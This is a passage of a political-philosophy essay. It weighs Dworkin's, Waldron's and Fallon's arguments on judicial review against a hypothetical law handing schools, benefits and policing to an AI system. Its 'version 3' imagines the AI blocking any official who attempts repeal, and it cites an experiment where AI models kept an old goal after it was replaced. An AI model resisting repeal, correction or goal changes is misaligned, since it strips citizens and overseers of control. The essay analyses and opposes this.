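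In version 2, repeal is legal but so disruptive that a majority might keep a law it regretted. Dworkin's conditions give little further reason to object to this. The principle of participation forbids rules that reduce some people's power out of disrespect, but nobody dismissed the teachers and caseworkers out of disrespect, and their dismissal makes repeal harder for all voters alike. A majority could also sincerely cite the months of unpaid benefits that repeal would cause as a reason to leave the system running. The community's complaint about independence grows stronger the longer the schools follow the charter, but it concerns what the schools do and would be the same if repeal were easy.

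Version 3 directly undermines participation. Once the system can stop any official who tries to carry out a repeal, no voter can affect how the country runs its schools, benefits or police. All citizens lose this power equally, but a dictator's subjects are equally powerless too. From the day after the vote, the 60% who voted for the law are in the same position as the community, and people born later never had a part in the decision.

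Supporters of version 3 could reply that citizens still elect a legislature that sets taxes and conducts foreign policy, and that every constitution puts some subjects beyond an ordinary vote. But a constitution that forbids an established church prevents the government from acting on that subject, whereas under version 3 the government acts on schooling and policing every day and no voter can influence how. Supporters could also quote Dworkin, who says that a provision is not undemocratic merely because a majority cannot change it. But he says this of provisions that set up democratic institutions, and an AI system that answers to nobody is not a democratic institution.

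Dworkin's remark about majorities that solidify their power fits version 3 closely, but not perfectly, because new majorities could still form. They just could not act on this subject. If democracy gains when the current majority cannot prevent its opponents from becoming a majority, it seems to gain also when the current majority cannot stop those opponents from acting on this subject once they win.

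Version 3 could meet the condition of stake when it passes and fail it later. Dworkin's utilitarian society meets it because its members widely accept the view of equal concern behind its laws. The charter fixes the view that a legislature held in one year. If 90% of voters come to think that this view treats some people unjustly, the country will be governed by a view of equal concern that hardly anyone holds. A court that examined the law when it passed would find that it was made in good faith and would have no reason under this condition to block it.

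Version 3 also endangers independence, even if elections continue. A permanent official set of values that the state teaches to each new generation comes close to the collective judgment that Dworkin considers monolithic. But if schools taught the charter as one view among several and the police ignored dissent, citizens would keep their own opinions and lose only the power to act on them. Permanence makes a breach of independence more likely and much more serious, but the breach itself would lie in how the system treats people's beliefs. Participation, however, is certain to fail, because the charter bans repeal whatever else it contains.

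### Waldron's objections

Waldron agrees with Dworkin that democracy depends on rights, and that a majority which holds a minority in contempt cannot expect the minority to regard its decisions as legitimate. But he argues that review by judges still has drawbacks.

Waldron's best-known example concerns the voting system. Suppose British politicians cannot agree on whether to adopt proportional representation, so the Queen loses patience and imposes it, and the new system really is more democratic. New Zealand settled the same question through two referendums, about a year apart, with a public debate in between. If only the result mattered, the Queen's decree would be just as democratic as the referendums, and Waldron thinks this is plainly false. When an unelected body makes a binding decision about democracy, something is lost even if the decision is correct. If voters make the wrong decision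 themselves, they can at least take comfort that it was their own.

This objection defeats the claim that enforcing the conditions takes nothing away from self-government. Dworkin admitted that a fairer tax imposed by experts would be a loss to self-government, and he gives no good reason why there would be no such loss when the subject is voting or free speech. But Waldron allows that a correct ruling also brings a democratic gain to weigh against the loss. If a court blocked version 3, voters would lose one decision and keep the power to make every later one about schools, benefits and policing. People born after the vote would not have the comfort he describes, because they would be living with somebody else's mistake.

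Waldron also argues that citizens cannot choose institutions by their results when they disagree about which results are good. A libertarian would design a constitution to protect free markets, a social democrat would design a different one, and neither could present their design to the other as neutral. Likewise, supporters of the example statute would want the question of religious freedom to go to whichever body is likely to uphold the charter, and opponents would want it to go to whichever body is likely to reject it. The two sides are more likely to agree on whether a later legislature could carry out a repeal, since that is mostly a question about what the system does, but they might still disagree about whether permanence is bad.

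Waldron's most damaging argument concerns a society where the conditions of membership do not hold. Dworkin supposes that a contemptuous majority loses its authority and that a court may then step in. Waldron replies that contempt on that scale would discredit every institution, since judges come from the same society and are appointed by the same people. If the conditions do hold, the majority is entitled to decide. Waldron imagines a community that votes to abolish a right that all its members have and some consider essential to democracy. The losers cannot call the vote illegitimate, because everyone still had the right when it took place. They can only question later decisions.

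Dworkin's modest version of stake requires only that a community make a good-faith attempt at equal concern. A community whose members take rights seriously will usually have done so, however much they disagree about what rights require. Waldron denies that such disagreement shows indifference. Supreme Court justices constantly disagree about rights and decide by five votes to four, yet nobody concludes that they do not care. In *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010), Waldron complains that he has spent more than twenty years asking defenders of judicial review why courts may decide by majority vote if legislatures should not, and that he no longer expects an honourable answer.

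A defender of Dworkin could say that contempt comes in degrees, and that judges with secure jobs may resist a hostile majority when politicians facing re-election would not. That may be true in some countries, but it does not follow from the idea of membership and needs evidence of how courts have behaved.

Waldron's reasoning supports an objection to permanent laws that he did not make himself. If the right in his example is the power to repeal, the vote for version 3 takes place while everyone still has that power, so the law is legitimate on the day it passes. The legitimacy of everything that comes later is in doubt. In an ordinary democracy, the losers could campaign to restore the right. Waldron says that even a vote to restore it would be open to doubt, but that vote could at least happen and take effect, whereas under version 3 it could not. The system would therefore govern indefinitely,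 on the authority of a single vote, under conditions that one side always regarded as illegitimate.

Waldron responds to the objection that a majority should not decide whether its own decision was acceptable, because nobody should be a judge in his own case. He answers that whoever has the last word judges their own case, including a supreme court, and that the principle properly applies when one party decides a dispute and excludes the other. This is a good defence of a legislature in which everyone has a representative. It would not defend the AI system in version 3, which decides, without letting anyone vote on the question, whether a vote for repeal breaches the charter that gives the system its power.

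### What legislatures add

Dworkin also argues in *Freedom's Law* that judicial review can improve public debate. He thought that after *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court recognized a right to abortion, Americans debated abortion with more subtlety than people in countries where legislatures decided the issue. Waldron disagrees. In his experience, the British and New Zealand debates were at least as good, and participants did not have to connect their arguments to an eighteenth-century text. He adds that even an intelligent debate is a poor substitute for self-government if the people debating will not make the decision.

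Latham (2018), in *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy*, criticizes Dworkin using Dworkin's own method. Dworkin held that we understand a practice by asking what values it expresses at its best. Latham says that Dworkin, in writing about democracy, applied this method only to voting. Dworkin rejected the idea that democracy is a matter of counting votes, but he still started from equal votes and treated representative government as a departure that only better decisions could justify.

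Latham argues that a legislature does more than add up preferences. Its members are numerous and mostly not specialists, so they bring many points of view to a question, and their arguments help turn scattered opinions into a considered public view. Citizens can put a case to their representative without phrasing it as a legal claim. Protesters in Britain gather outside Parliament, even though it rarely changes what the government proposes, because they regard it as the place for national debate. Going to court, by contrast, means making a claim against the community in language that usually requires a lawyer. If people come to see litigation as the highest form of citizenship, Latham thinks, they will find it harder to regard the laws as something they make together.

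*Democracy and Judicial Review*, a reply to Waldron, argues that judicial review lets individuals assert their rights against the government much as they already do against one another, and that this is valuable even if courts decide no better than legislatures. The religious community might agree, since its members, 8% of the population, can get a hearing in court without having to find allies.

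Latham admits he is describing an ideal. Legislators are disproportionately white, male and well off, and fewer than 4% of those across the European Union come from blue-collar jobs. They often vote with their party whatever the arguments. He accepts that a bad enough legislature would have none of the merits he describes, and that Dworkin's case for review might then succeed as a response to particular circumstances. This is a large concession, because a country about to give up control of its schools and police might not have a legislature that works well.

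Even a perfect legislature would lose most of these merits under version 3. Its members could still debate schools and policing, and crowds could still gather outside, but neither could change how the system ran those services. Latham's defence of legislatures is therefore also a reason to prevent such a law. It doesn't settle who should prevent it, but he gives one reason not to rely on judges. He warns that legislators may stop deliberating about principle if people stop expecting them to. Members who assumed that a court would catch any clause barring repeal would have less reason to look for one in a long security bill before they voted.

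## Waldron's case against judicial review

Latham's warning about judges rests on an ideal of what a legislature can be, while Waldron's argument requires only a legislature that works reasonably well. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron objects to strong review without judging particular rulings, and he says from the start that his objection holds only under certain conditions. He argues that courts are no better than legislatures at determining what rights people have, and that giving judges the final decision takes away citizens' equal say. If he is right, the religious community that opposes the example statute should look to the legislature for protection, at least while the legislature can still act.

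### The four assumptions

Waldron's core case is a society that meets his four assumptions. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order. All adults can vote, elections are fair and regular, and a large legislature debates bills in several stages, usually in two chambers. People keep these arrangements under review and can change any that treat some voters unequally. Waldron expects some of the legislature's laws to be unjust, and expects people to disagree about which.

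The society also has independent courts that work well and already review what officials do. They could review legislation too if given the task. They wait for a litigant to bring a claim, hear two opposing sides, and build on their own past decisions.

Waldron assumes a society in which most people, including most officials, are committed to individual and minority rights. They have adopted a bill of rights, which may or may not be entrenched, and they accept that the majority's convenience is not enough reason to deny someone an important liberty. He makes this assumption partly because he is tired of hearing that opponents of judicial review do not believe in rights.

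Finally, these people disagree in good faith about what rights require. One of his examples is whether religious freedom entitles believers to exemptions from laws that apply to everyone, which is close to the dispute over the example statute. A bill of rights is relevant to such questions but does not settle them, because its drafters often chose bland wording to avoid their own disagreements. There may well be a correct answer, but reasonable people will still disagree about what it is.

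People who disagree about rights still have to act together, so they need a way to settle the matter. Waldron argues that a rule letting the legislature's decision stand unless it violates rights would not settle it, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights. They need a procedure that both sides can accept whatever they think of the result. He distinguishes outcome-related reasons for choosing a procedure, which concern how likely it is to reach the right answer, from process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to take part. For example, a mother is entitled to decide whether to punish her child, even if a stranger on a bus might judge better whether the child deserves it.

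### Whether courts reach better answers

Defenders of judicial review often say that judges see how a law affects a real person, but Waldron considers this mostly a myth. By the time a case reaches a supreme court, he says, advocacy groups have picked the plaintiff to illustrate a general argument, and the judges discuss the question in general terms. Legislators also hear about individual cases. New Jersey, for example, set up its register of sex offenders after the murder of Megan Kanka.

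He also doubts that the text of a bill of rights helps judges think clearly. They argue about its wording and theories of interpretation, and its omissions can mislead them. If it protects property but does not mention welfare, judges may give property too much weight and strike down laws meant to help the poor.

Waldron's main evidence about the quality of reasoning is a comparison of how the House of Commons and the US Supreme Court dealt with abortion. In 1966 the Commons debated the principles of a bill to liberalize British abortion law, and the debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Members of both main parties spoke on each side. They discussed the status of the fetus, the situation of pregnant women, and what the law should do about private moral choices. Opponents of the bill, who expected to lose, praised the respect with which the others had listened. The Supreme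 Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* is about fifty pages long, but Waldron finds only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive choice, and a few more that mostly report the variety of views about the fetus. He thinks this is understandable, because judges worry about whether they are entitled to decide and so spend their pages showing that text and precedent authorize them.

The comparison shows that a legislature can discuss rights well, but not how often legislatures do so. The parties had suspended their usual discipline for that debate, which governments seldom do for a security bill. Waldron admits that legislators sometimes act from panic or repeat slogans. He regards this as a failure by the legislature's own standards, whereas a court that concentrates on precedent is doing what people expect of it.

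The legal philosopher Joseph Raz suspected that in many countries legislators are too attached to sectional interests even to try to find out what rights people have. Waldron answers that judges give way to the same pressures. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court refused to protect citizens of Japanese descent from internment. Raz also acknowledged that people unaffected by a decision may not try hard to get it right. Waldron concludes that outcome-related reasons are at best inconclusive.

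### What to tell the citizen who loses

The process-related argument begins with a citizen who must live under a decision about rights that she thinks is wrong. She has considered the matter carefully and nobody can change her mind, so the only thing left to show her is that the procedure was fair. She might ask why some 500 legislators should decide a question that affects her and millions of others, and why the legislators who agreed with her did not count for more.

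A citizen who disagrees with a law may ask why these legislators got to decide and why her side's views did not count for more. Waldron thinks a legislature has reasonably good answers. The legislators decide because she and every other citizen had equal votes in choosing them. Her side's views did not count for more because majority decision gives each opinion as much weight as it can have while all opinions count equally. Majority voting in elections and again in the chamber comes fairly close to a majority vote of the whole people.

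A court of nine judges has much weaker answers. The judges have some democratic standing because an elected president nominated them and elected senators confirmed them, but legislators have far more because they regularly face the voters. Waldron treats the citizen's complaint, "How dare they exclude my say", as a claim of right and more than regret at missing the benefits of feeling included. A convincing case that courts protect rights better might outweigh her complaint, but Waldron has already argued that nobody has made one.

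### Why judges count votes too

When judges disagree, they decide by majority vote, as legislators do. In *Citizens United* (2010), five Supreme Court justices outvoted four to strike down part of a campaign finance law that had passed the House of Representatives by 240 votes to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. In *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) looks for a justification for letting judges decide by majority vote and does not find a strong one.

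Efficiency alone does not justify letting a majority of judges decide, since tossing a coin would be quicker. A more promising justification, from the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is that a majority can be more likely to be right than a single judge. Suppose each judge votes independently and has a 60% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers. A majority of three judges will then be right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of nine about 73%. But if each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority of nine will be right about 27% of the time. Waldron points out that the losing side in a bitter dispute usually thinks the judges who outvoted it are bad at this kind of question. Condorcet's result therefore gives the people who most need a reason to accept the ruling no reason to do so.

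Fairness supports majority voting among citizens, who are entitled to equal treatment, and among legislators, who represent equal numbers of citizens, but judges represent nobody. The best fairness argument Waldron can find for majority voting among judges is that giving one judge fewer votes would slight the people who elected the president who appointed that judge, and he admits that this is very indirect. Dworkin had replied that the highest court's use of majority voting does not show that the method is intrinsically fair, because no higher court exists to review its decisions. Waldron accepts that this clears defenders of judicial review of inconsistency, but it does not explain why five votes of nine should be enough. Nebraska requires five of its seven supreme court judges to agree before they strike down a law, and North Dakota requires four of five.

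He does not present this as a reason to abolish judicial review. He thinks it shows that Bickel's difficulty is really counter-democratic, because review replaces a majority of voters or legislators with a majority of judges. If five of nine judges blocked the example statute, a margin of one would defeat a law that 60% of voters supported. A rule like Nebraska's would prevent that, but it would also let version 3 stand if only five of the nine recognized what it did.

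### When the assumptions fail

Waldron accepts that his argument does not apply to societies that lack one of the four conditions, which he calls non-core cases. This does not mean that they should have judicial review, because other objections may remain and their judges may be as corrupt or prejudiced as their legislators. Review might also slow reform of the legislature, for much the same reason that Latham gives. Waldron has heard people say this about American state legislatures but does not know how far it is true.

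Waldron takes most seriously the case of a minority that faces prejudice and cannot form alliances. The argument for judges then depends on who sympathizes with the minority. If the sympathy exists mainly among the political elite, sympathetic judges can act on it more safely than legislators, who may lose their seats. If ordinary people have more of it, elections bring it into the legislature, but no comparable process brings it into the courts. Waldron observes that defenders of judicial review always seem to expect sympathy among elites, an expectation he thinks fits very old prejudices about democracy.

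This cannot be settled in general, and it matters for the example statute. Judges might well understand religious freedom better than the average voter. But if the public is warier than officials about handing services to AI, a legislature may protect the community better than a court. American experience suggests that a minority may need both courts and legislatures. The Supreme Court attacked segregation in *Brown*, but Waldron notes that the decisive difference came only when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act.

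### After the vote on the example statute

All four of Waldron's assumptions could hold when the legislature passes the example statute, and his argument would then apply fully to version 1. The community has lost a fair vote on a disputed question, and it can try to win the next one. Repealing version 2 would be painful, but the legislature could still do it, and Waldron's assumptions don't guarantee that changing course will be easy.

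Version 3 makes the first assumption false for everyone who lives under it. Waldron describes institutions that can correct their own unfairness, but the country's institutions could no longer do this for schools, benefits and policing. On these subjects, the country is a core case when it votes and stops being one as soon as the system starts. Waldron discusses both core and non-core cases, but not a decision that turns a core case into a non-core one.

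Suppose a woman turns 18 the following year and thinks the charter violates her rights. She had no part in choosing the legislators who made the decision. If she asks why the people who agree with her do not count for more, nobody can give the usual answer that every vote has equal weight, because no vote on the matter now has any weight. Most laws are older than some of the people who must obey them, but a legislature can repeal an ordinary law, and its members answer to today's voters if they leave it in place, whereas nobody answers to her for version 3.

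Its supporters could say that everyone who was an adult at the time had an equal vote on whether to make the law permanent. That is a fair reply at first to the people who took part and lost, but it gets weaker as years pass and they change their minds, and it never applies to those who came later. As in Waldron's example of the abolished right, equal participation can justify the vote but not what follows it. *Five to Four* mentions another reason for losers to accept a majority decision, which is that they may be in the majority next time. Waldron takes this reason from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century observer of American democracy, and version 3 removes it too.

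Waldron might respond that a society with the democratic culture he describes would never pass such a law. Perhaps it would not pass one knowingly, but members who valued political equality might still miss a clause that treated repeal as sabotage.

None of this shows that a court should step in, since Waldron insists on comparing institutions even when his assumptions fail. Someone who voted for version 3 and saw a court strike it down could ask the judges her two questions and get the same poor answers as before. But she would lose only that one decision and could campaign to enact the same charter as version 1. Blocking version 3 harms the value Waldron cares most about less than allowing it would, whichever institution blocks it.

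### Permanent decisions that leave voting intact

A decision can be permanent without taking away anyone's vote. Suppose the legislature publishes the complete software that runs the schools so that anyone can inspect it. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The religious community objects that the system learned from its children's school records and that strangers may be able to extract those records. If that happens, the children lose their privacy permanently.

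Waldron's case is much stronger here. People who take privacy seriously can disagree about whether public inspection is worth the risk. Later voters cannot undo the release, but they have an equal say in what the schools do next, how to punish misuse of the records and whether to compensate the families. The woman who has just turned 18 inherits a bad situation, as every generation does, but she also has the power to respond to it.

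A court that could block anything irreversible would also have very wide power, and might rule on demolishing a building or going to war. Waldron credits the British Parliament with handling several decisions well in the 1960s, including the abolition of capital punishment, and an execution is as irreversible as anything a government does. The permanence of a mistake may be a reason for extra care in such cases, but it is not evidence that judges would make fewer mistakes, and it does not deprive citizens of their standing to decide.

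### Who decides what is permanent

People can disagree in good faith about permanence as well as about rights, so a rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it is irreversible has the same problem as a rule that it stands unless it violates rights. Supporters of the statute may believe that engineers could disconnect the system, or that it would obey a clear vote for repeal. Opponents could cite the experiment in which two AI models in a simulated hedge fund kept pursuing their old goal after researchers had replaced it. Supporters could reply that a simulated hedge fund is a poor guide to a national government.

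Judges hear evidence from a limited number of parties, and their legal training does not prepare them to predict how an AI system will behave in twenty years. A legislative committee can call more witnesses and return to the subject every year. If both courts and legislatures have to guess, Waldron can ask why the guess of nine judges should override that of several hundred elected legislators.

This is a good reply where permanence depends on a forecast. In version 2, a judge would have to make a political judgment about how much disruption future voters would put up with. Version 3 is easier, because the ban on repeal is part of the law. Without knowing how the software works, a judge can see that repeal is a breach under the charter, or work out whether a clause on sabotage covers a vote of the legislature. Waldron complains that judges are preoccupied with the wording of texts, but here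 judges need to examine the wording. If the supporters believe that the system would never resist a repeal, they lose little when a court removes the clause requiring it to.

Timing is a more serious obstacle. A ruling on version 3 would have to come before the system started, but the courts in Waldron's second assumption rule only when someone brings a case. Waldron says that a court that reviews bills in the final stages of passage can come close to being another chamber of the legislature, and that the case against giving an unelected body this power may be much the same.

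### Whether majority decision is neutral

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that people disagree about what treating one another as equals requires, so any rich account of it would favour one side, and only equal votes and majority decision are left. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, replies that this is one more disputed account of equal respect. Someone who believes that equal respect includes protection for certain rights will not see a procedure without that protection as neutral. Waldron partly answers this objection in *The Core of the Case*. He grants that people disagree about procedures too, but says they must still choose one and cannot ignore fairness and voice when they do.

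Eisgruber agrees with Waldron that the people should govern themselves on questions of justice, but he denies that the legislature, or even the voters, are the same as the people. He argues that a voter holds a kind of office with its own incentives. A voter chooses among a few candidates, gives no reasons, acts in secret and knows that one ballot will almost certainly not change the result. Voters therefore have little reason to study a moral question and can easily vote for lower taxes instead. A judge with a secure job has no career to advance, and politicians will have chosen someone with mainstream views. Eisgruber therefore sees judicial review as one more way for a people to govern itself, much like an independent central bank.

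His comparison with the Federal Reserve fits permanent laws quite well. Americans shield the Fed from elections partly because voters and politicians may be tempted to put short-term gains ahead of long-term interests, and that temptation is greater when the people who will live with the consequences cannot yet vote. But he acknowledges that his claim is a practical one about which body better represents the people on a given subject. Waldron responds to such arguments that judges' democratic credentials do not come close to those of legislators, and that relying on those credentials weakens the claim that judges offer something distinctive.

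Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that two views Waldron seems to hold together imply that no government is legitimate, including one that decides by majority vote. The first is that political power is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably object to its basis. The second is that people can reasonably disagree about everything to do with justice and legitimacy. Estlund thinks Waldron should narrow the second view and say that certain objections are unreasonable even though they are neither mad nor malicious.

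Estlund then asks what makes majority decision better than a coin toss, which is just as fair to everyone. Waldron answers that it gives each person the largest equal chance of deciding the result. For example, if there are 101 voters and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, one voter has about an 8% chance of breaking a tie. If the group instead drew one person's ballot at random, each voter would have a 1% chance of being picked. But Estlund doubts that fairness alone explains why a larger equal chance is better, and he notes that this standard would favour tiny legislatures, since the chance of breaking a tie falls as the group grows.

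The dispute affects whether Waldron can object to version 3. That version of the law leaves all citizens equally powerless, so he has no objection if fairness means only equality. To object, he needs the stronger principle that each person should have the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. Version 1 satisfies this principle and version 3 does not. Waldron states the principle in *The Core of the Case*, so he can condemn version 3 on his own terms, but he must rely on the part of his theory that Estlund found hardest to explain.

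Estlund would instead say that decisions by large, varied groups who argue with one another have authority because such groups tend to reach good answers. This does little to support the authority of judges, since people can reasonably doubt the moral expertise of any small elite, and they could doubt an AI system's expertise for the same reason. Estlund's view also counts against version 3, under which argument could keep improving people's views without improving the law.

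### Rights as a condition of majority rule

Kaufman and Runnels (2016), in *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review*, argue that Waldron answers the wrong opponents. He spends much of his essay denying that courts produce better results, but Dworkin and others defend rights as part of what makes a government democratic, regardless of results. This criticism is only partly fair, because Waldron's *The Core of the Case* includes a reply to that view, and Dworkin wrote in *Freedom's Law* that he saw no alternative to a "result-driven" standard for choosing institutions. Kaufman and Runnels say he meant results on the moral question of what democracy requires. But choosing a body because it answers that question well is still choosing it for its results, which is the kind of reason Waldron was discussing.

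They also think it implausible that most members of a society are deeply committed to minority rights, and cite Bosnia, Rwanda and Darfur. Those are non-core cases, and it is hard to believe that a constitutional court would have stopped the killing in any of them. The criticism is stronger for countries that look healthy. A majority may care about rights in general but not think much about a small religious community, and Waldron's assumption gives no way to detect this in advance. The assumption is riskier to rely on under Version 3, because the majority's commitment could fade after the vote and there would be no later election in which the community could find out.

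The philosopher Annabelle Lever, who wrote *Democracy and Judicial Review*, concedes more to Waldron. According to Kaufman and Runnels, she accepts that the argument from outcomes is inconclusive, while the legal scholar Richard Fallon defends review as an additional veto against violations of rights. Lever disagrees with Waldron about process, because courts let a wronged person challenge power as an individual. That opportunity may matter even more to one disabled person whose benefits an algorithm has cut than to the religious community, which can at least campaign as a group.

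In reply to a similar argument, Waldron says that people go to court when they want their opinions to carry more weight than an election would give them. This describes many lawsuits, and under version 1 it might describe the community's lawsuit. He adds that going to court may be more respectable when other channels of political change are blocked. Under version 3 those channels are blocked for everyone, so a citizen who sued to restore the power of repeal would be asking for no more influence than her neighbours would get.

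## Whether permanence changes the case for majority decision

Waldron's argument depends on majority decision being a fair way to settle disagreements. Dworkin denied that it is fair in itself, and in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) he illustrated this with an example in which the loser can never vote again.

### The lifeboat

Dworkin imagines an overcrowded lifeboat in which everyone will drown unless one passenger goes overboard. He thinks a vote would be close to the worst way of choosing the victim, because passengers would spare their friends and get rid of people they disliked. Drawing lots would give each of them the same chance of staying alive. He adds that the same attachments and antagonisms spoil politics on a much larger scale. In the manuscript Waldron read, Dworkin wrote that this makes the idea that majority vote is intrinsically fair "seem silly", but he changed this to "at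 least dubious" in the published book.

Waldron agrees that the passengers should not vote on a victim, but he thinks this shows little about politics, where legislators mostly vote on general rules. Suppose some passengers want to draw lots, while others want to examine everyone's health and sacrifice someone unlikely to survive anyway. It does not seem unfair to debate these two principles and then vote. Waldron finds a hint of this in *United States v. Holmes* (1842). The crew of a lifeboat in danger of sinking had thrown fourteen passengers into the sea, after the mate told them to spare the women and not to separate married couples. The judge told the jury that any sailors the boat could do without should have gone before the passengers, and that people in an equal position should draw lots. A prosecutor argued that the crew should have warned everyone on board, so that "common settlement"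 could fix the principle of sacrifice.

Dworkin anticipated this suggestion. He argues that a majority vote cannot settle whether the majority should decide. If a majority first votes to hold an election and then votes to throw out the cabin boy, he says, it acts no more fairly than if it had voted him out directly. Waldron replies that this objection applies only when voting is one of the methods under discussion, so a vote between drawing lots and using a health test would not be circular. In conversation, Dworkin suggested that the passengers would talk until the answer seemed clear. Waldron finds this too optimistic, and passengers in a sinking boat may have little time to talk.

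Waldron thinks the best explanation for why a vote on the victim is so distasteful is Dworkin's own, that personal favouritism and enmity would decide the matter. The reason cannot be that the vote singles out an individual, since voters do that whenever they elect a representative. Nor can it be that a life is at stake, since Supreme Court justices may decide by five votes to four whether an execution goes ahead. Dworkin had earlier called motives such as favouritism and enmity external preferences, meaning preferences about what should happen to other people. Waldron thinks they justify limiting majority decision in unusual cases, but not rejecting it as the basis of democracy.

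He also complains that the example leaves out the main argument for majority decision, Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. For a choice between two options, majority decision is the only procedure that is decisive, treats the options alike, treats the voters alike and responds positively to their votes.

Dworkin replied to Waldron that he had meant only that majority decision is not a general principle of fairness that holds in every context, according to Flores's *Ronald Dworkin's Justice for Hedgehogs and Partnership Conception of Democracy* (2010). He accepted that it is appropriate in politics when a government satisfies the conditions of legitimacy, and called judicial review one of several arrangements that might make it fairer. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name, he described the basic condition as equal concern and respect for everyone,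 which resembles his earlier conditions of stake and independence.

Flores thinks this fails to say when a majority vote is fair, and he proposes a test. A majority may make impartial decisions but not partial ones, in which the voters are themselves parties. Supreme Court justices may vote on whether a prisoner lives or dies, but if an earthquake trapped them and one had to die to save the rest, they could not fairly vote on which one. The test gives the right answer there but excludes too much, because citizens are parties to almost every law, including every tax. A narrower test would be more useful, one that treats a vote as suspect when most of the voters know beforehand that the loss will fall on somebody else.

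### Choosing a victim or choosing a rule

The example statute looks like a rule, but its general wording does not settle whether it is one. Its charter treats every faith alike, and its supporters may have nothing against the religious community. Yet if one passenger in the lifeboat is visibly ill, everybody on board knows that a vote for the health test is a vote against him. Legislators voting on the charter could likewise see that it would weigh most heavily on a community that makes up 8% of the population.

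The lifeboat comparison also fails because somebody in the boat has to die. Nobody has to lose in that sense under the charter, since the legislature could exempt the community's schools or let families choose. Drawing lots is attractive only where a sacrifice is unavoidable, and Dworkin himself thought it a bad idea to leave political decisions with vast consequences to chance. If a law does single out a victim, the natural remedy is to change it so that it doesn't.

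Permanence makes the community's loss more like drowning, since no later vote can make up for it. But it also makes voters less certain who will lose. Over a century, a supporter's grandchildren might join the community, and anyone's child might become disabled and depend on the benefits system. Dworkin used this kind of uncertainty in his theory of economic justice. In the Carnegie Council talk, he asked what insurance people would buy if they had equal wealth and faced equal risks. A permanent rule on disability benefits comes fairly close to putting everyone at risk. The charter's effect on today's religious parents is closer to choosing a victim, because everyone already knows who those parents are.

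A vote to authorize superintelligence is different again because, if it went badly, the people who voted for it would suffer along with everyone else, as lifeboat passengers would if they voted to steer into a storm. Personal enmity has little to do with such a choice, so the lifeboat example is no reason to take it away from voters.

Either lifeboat vote would set a rule for a single emergency. Version 3 of the statute, in which the AI system enforces the law against repeal, is more like a rule for every later emergency, which also binds people whom the boat picks up afterwards and who had no part in the common settlement. Version 3 also fails May's conditions, because the law stays in force however many people later vote for repeal. The procedure favours one option, and no one's vote can change the result. A supporter of majority decision therefore has a reason to oppose the ban on repeal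 without deciding whether the charter picks out a victim.

### The case for a second veto

Waldron asks whether courts or legislatures are better at identifying rights. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better, but asks whether a society might still want both to protect rights. Either institution can under-enforce rights, by letting a law that violates them stand, or over-enforce them, by blocking a law that violates none. If under-enforcement is usually worse, it may be sensible to require a law to satisfy both institutions, even if this leads to more mistakes in total.

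Fallon compares this to the jury in an American federal criminal trial, which can convict only if all twelve jurors agree. A majority vote with a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts. People accept the extra mistakes under the current rules because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The United States similarly makes legislation difficult to pass by requiring majorities in two chambers and giving the president a veto.

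He calls his case uneasy because it rests on four assumptions that he does not try to prove:

- Courts have a distinctive perspective, so they notice some violations that legislators miss.
- Legislatures are more likely to violate fundamental rights by acting than by failing to act.
- Some rights are more important than others and deserve more protection.
- A society can design judicial review so that wrongly blocked laws do less harm than the violations it prevents.

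Waldron could say that nobody knows whether the last assumption is true, and that outcomes therefore cannot settle the matter. Fallon replies that ignoring outcomes because they are uncertain is also a choice and could be just as mistaken.

If the assumptions hold, they also weaken Waldron's argument about fairness. Few people think it unfair that one juror can prevent a conviction, because the rule is meant to protect the innocent. Fallon thinks a citizen can have a similar reason to respect a ruling she dislikes, because it came from a system designed to make rights violations unlikely. This is a better reason than that judges are wiser than she is, but it is a good one only if the second veto prevents more harm than it causes, which depends partly on how long each kind of mistake lasts.

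### How long each mistake lasts

Fallon offers no formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake, but a simple one shows what permanence contributes. Let *p* be the probability that a law violates a right, *U* the loss from wrongly allowing it, and *O* the loss from wrongly blocking it. The expected loss from allowing the law is *p* × *U*, and the expected loss from blocking it is (1 − *p*) × *O*. Blocking is better when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

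*p* > *O* / (*U* + *O*).

In a criminal trial, someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should acquit whenever the chance of innocence is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

To isolate the effect of time, suppose that a year under a law that violates rights is exactly as bad as a year without a useful law. The following figures are illustrative.

| Case | Violation lasts | Benefit lost for | Block the law if *p* is above |
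|---|---|---|---|
| The law is repealable | 5 years | 5 years | 50% |
| The law is permanent, and blocking only delays its benefit | 100 years | 5 years | about 5% |
| The law is permanent, and blocking loses its benefit too | 100 years | 100 years | 50% |

Version 1 belongs in the first row. Version 3 probably belongs in the second, because if a court blocked it, the legislature could pass the same charter without the ban on repeal. The third row describes an opportunity that will not return, such as an international agreement on AI that a country can join only this year. If a court blocks the law that would let the country join, the court's decision is permanent too. Permanence is therefore a reason for courts to intervene only if upholding the law would be much harder to undo than blocking it.

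Fallon's claim that violations are worse than lost benefits is a separate consideration. If a year of violation is twice as bad as a year of lost benefits, the thresholds in the three rows become 33%, about 2.4% and 33%, which supports a somewhat more active court even for ordinary laws.

Real laws do not fit neatly into these rows, because a repealable law can last a long time if its opponents have little chance of winning. With an election every five years and a 10% chance of repeal at each, the law will last 50 years on average. If blocking it would delay its benefit by five years, the threshold is about 9%. So a persistent minority may have nearly as strong a case against an ordinary law as against a permanent one.

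Rulings can also last longer than the laws they block. The Supreme Court followed *Lochner* for 32 years. If a court would block a harmless law for 32 years by mistake, but a harmful law would last only five years without its intervention, the court should be at least 86% sure of a violation before acting. For version 1, this supports Waldron's preference for leaving the decision to the legislature.

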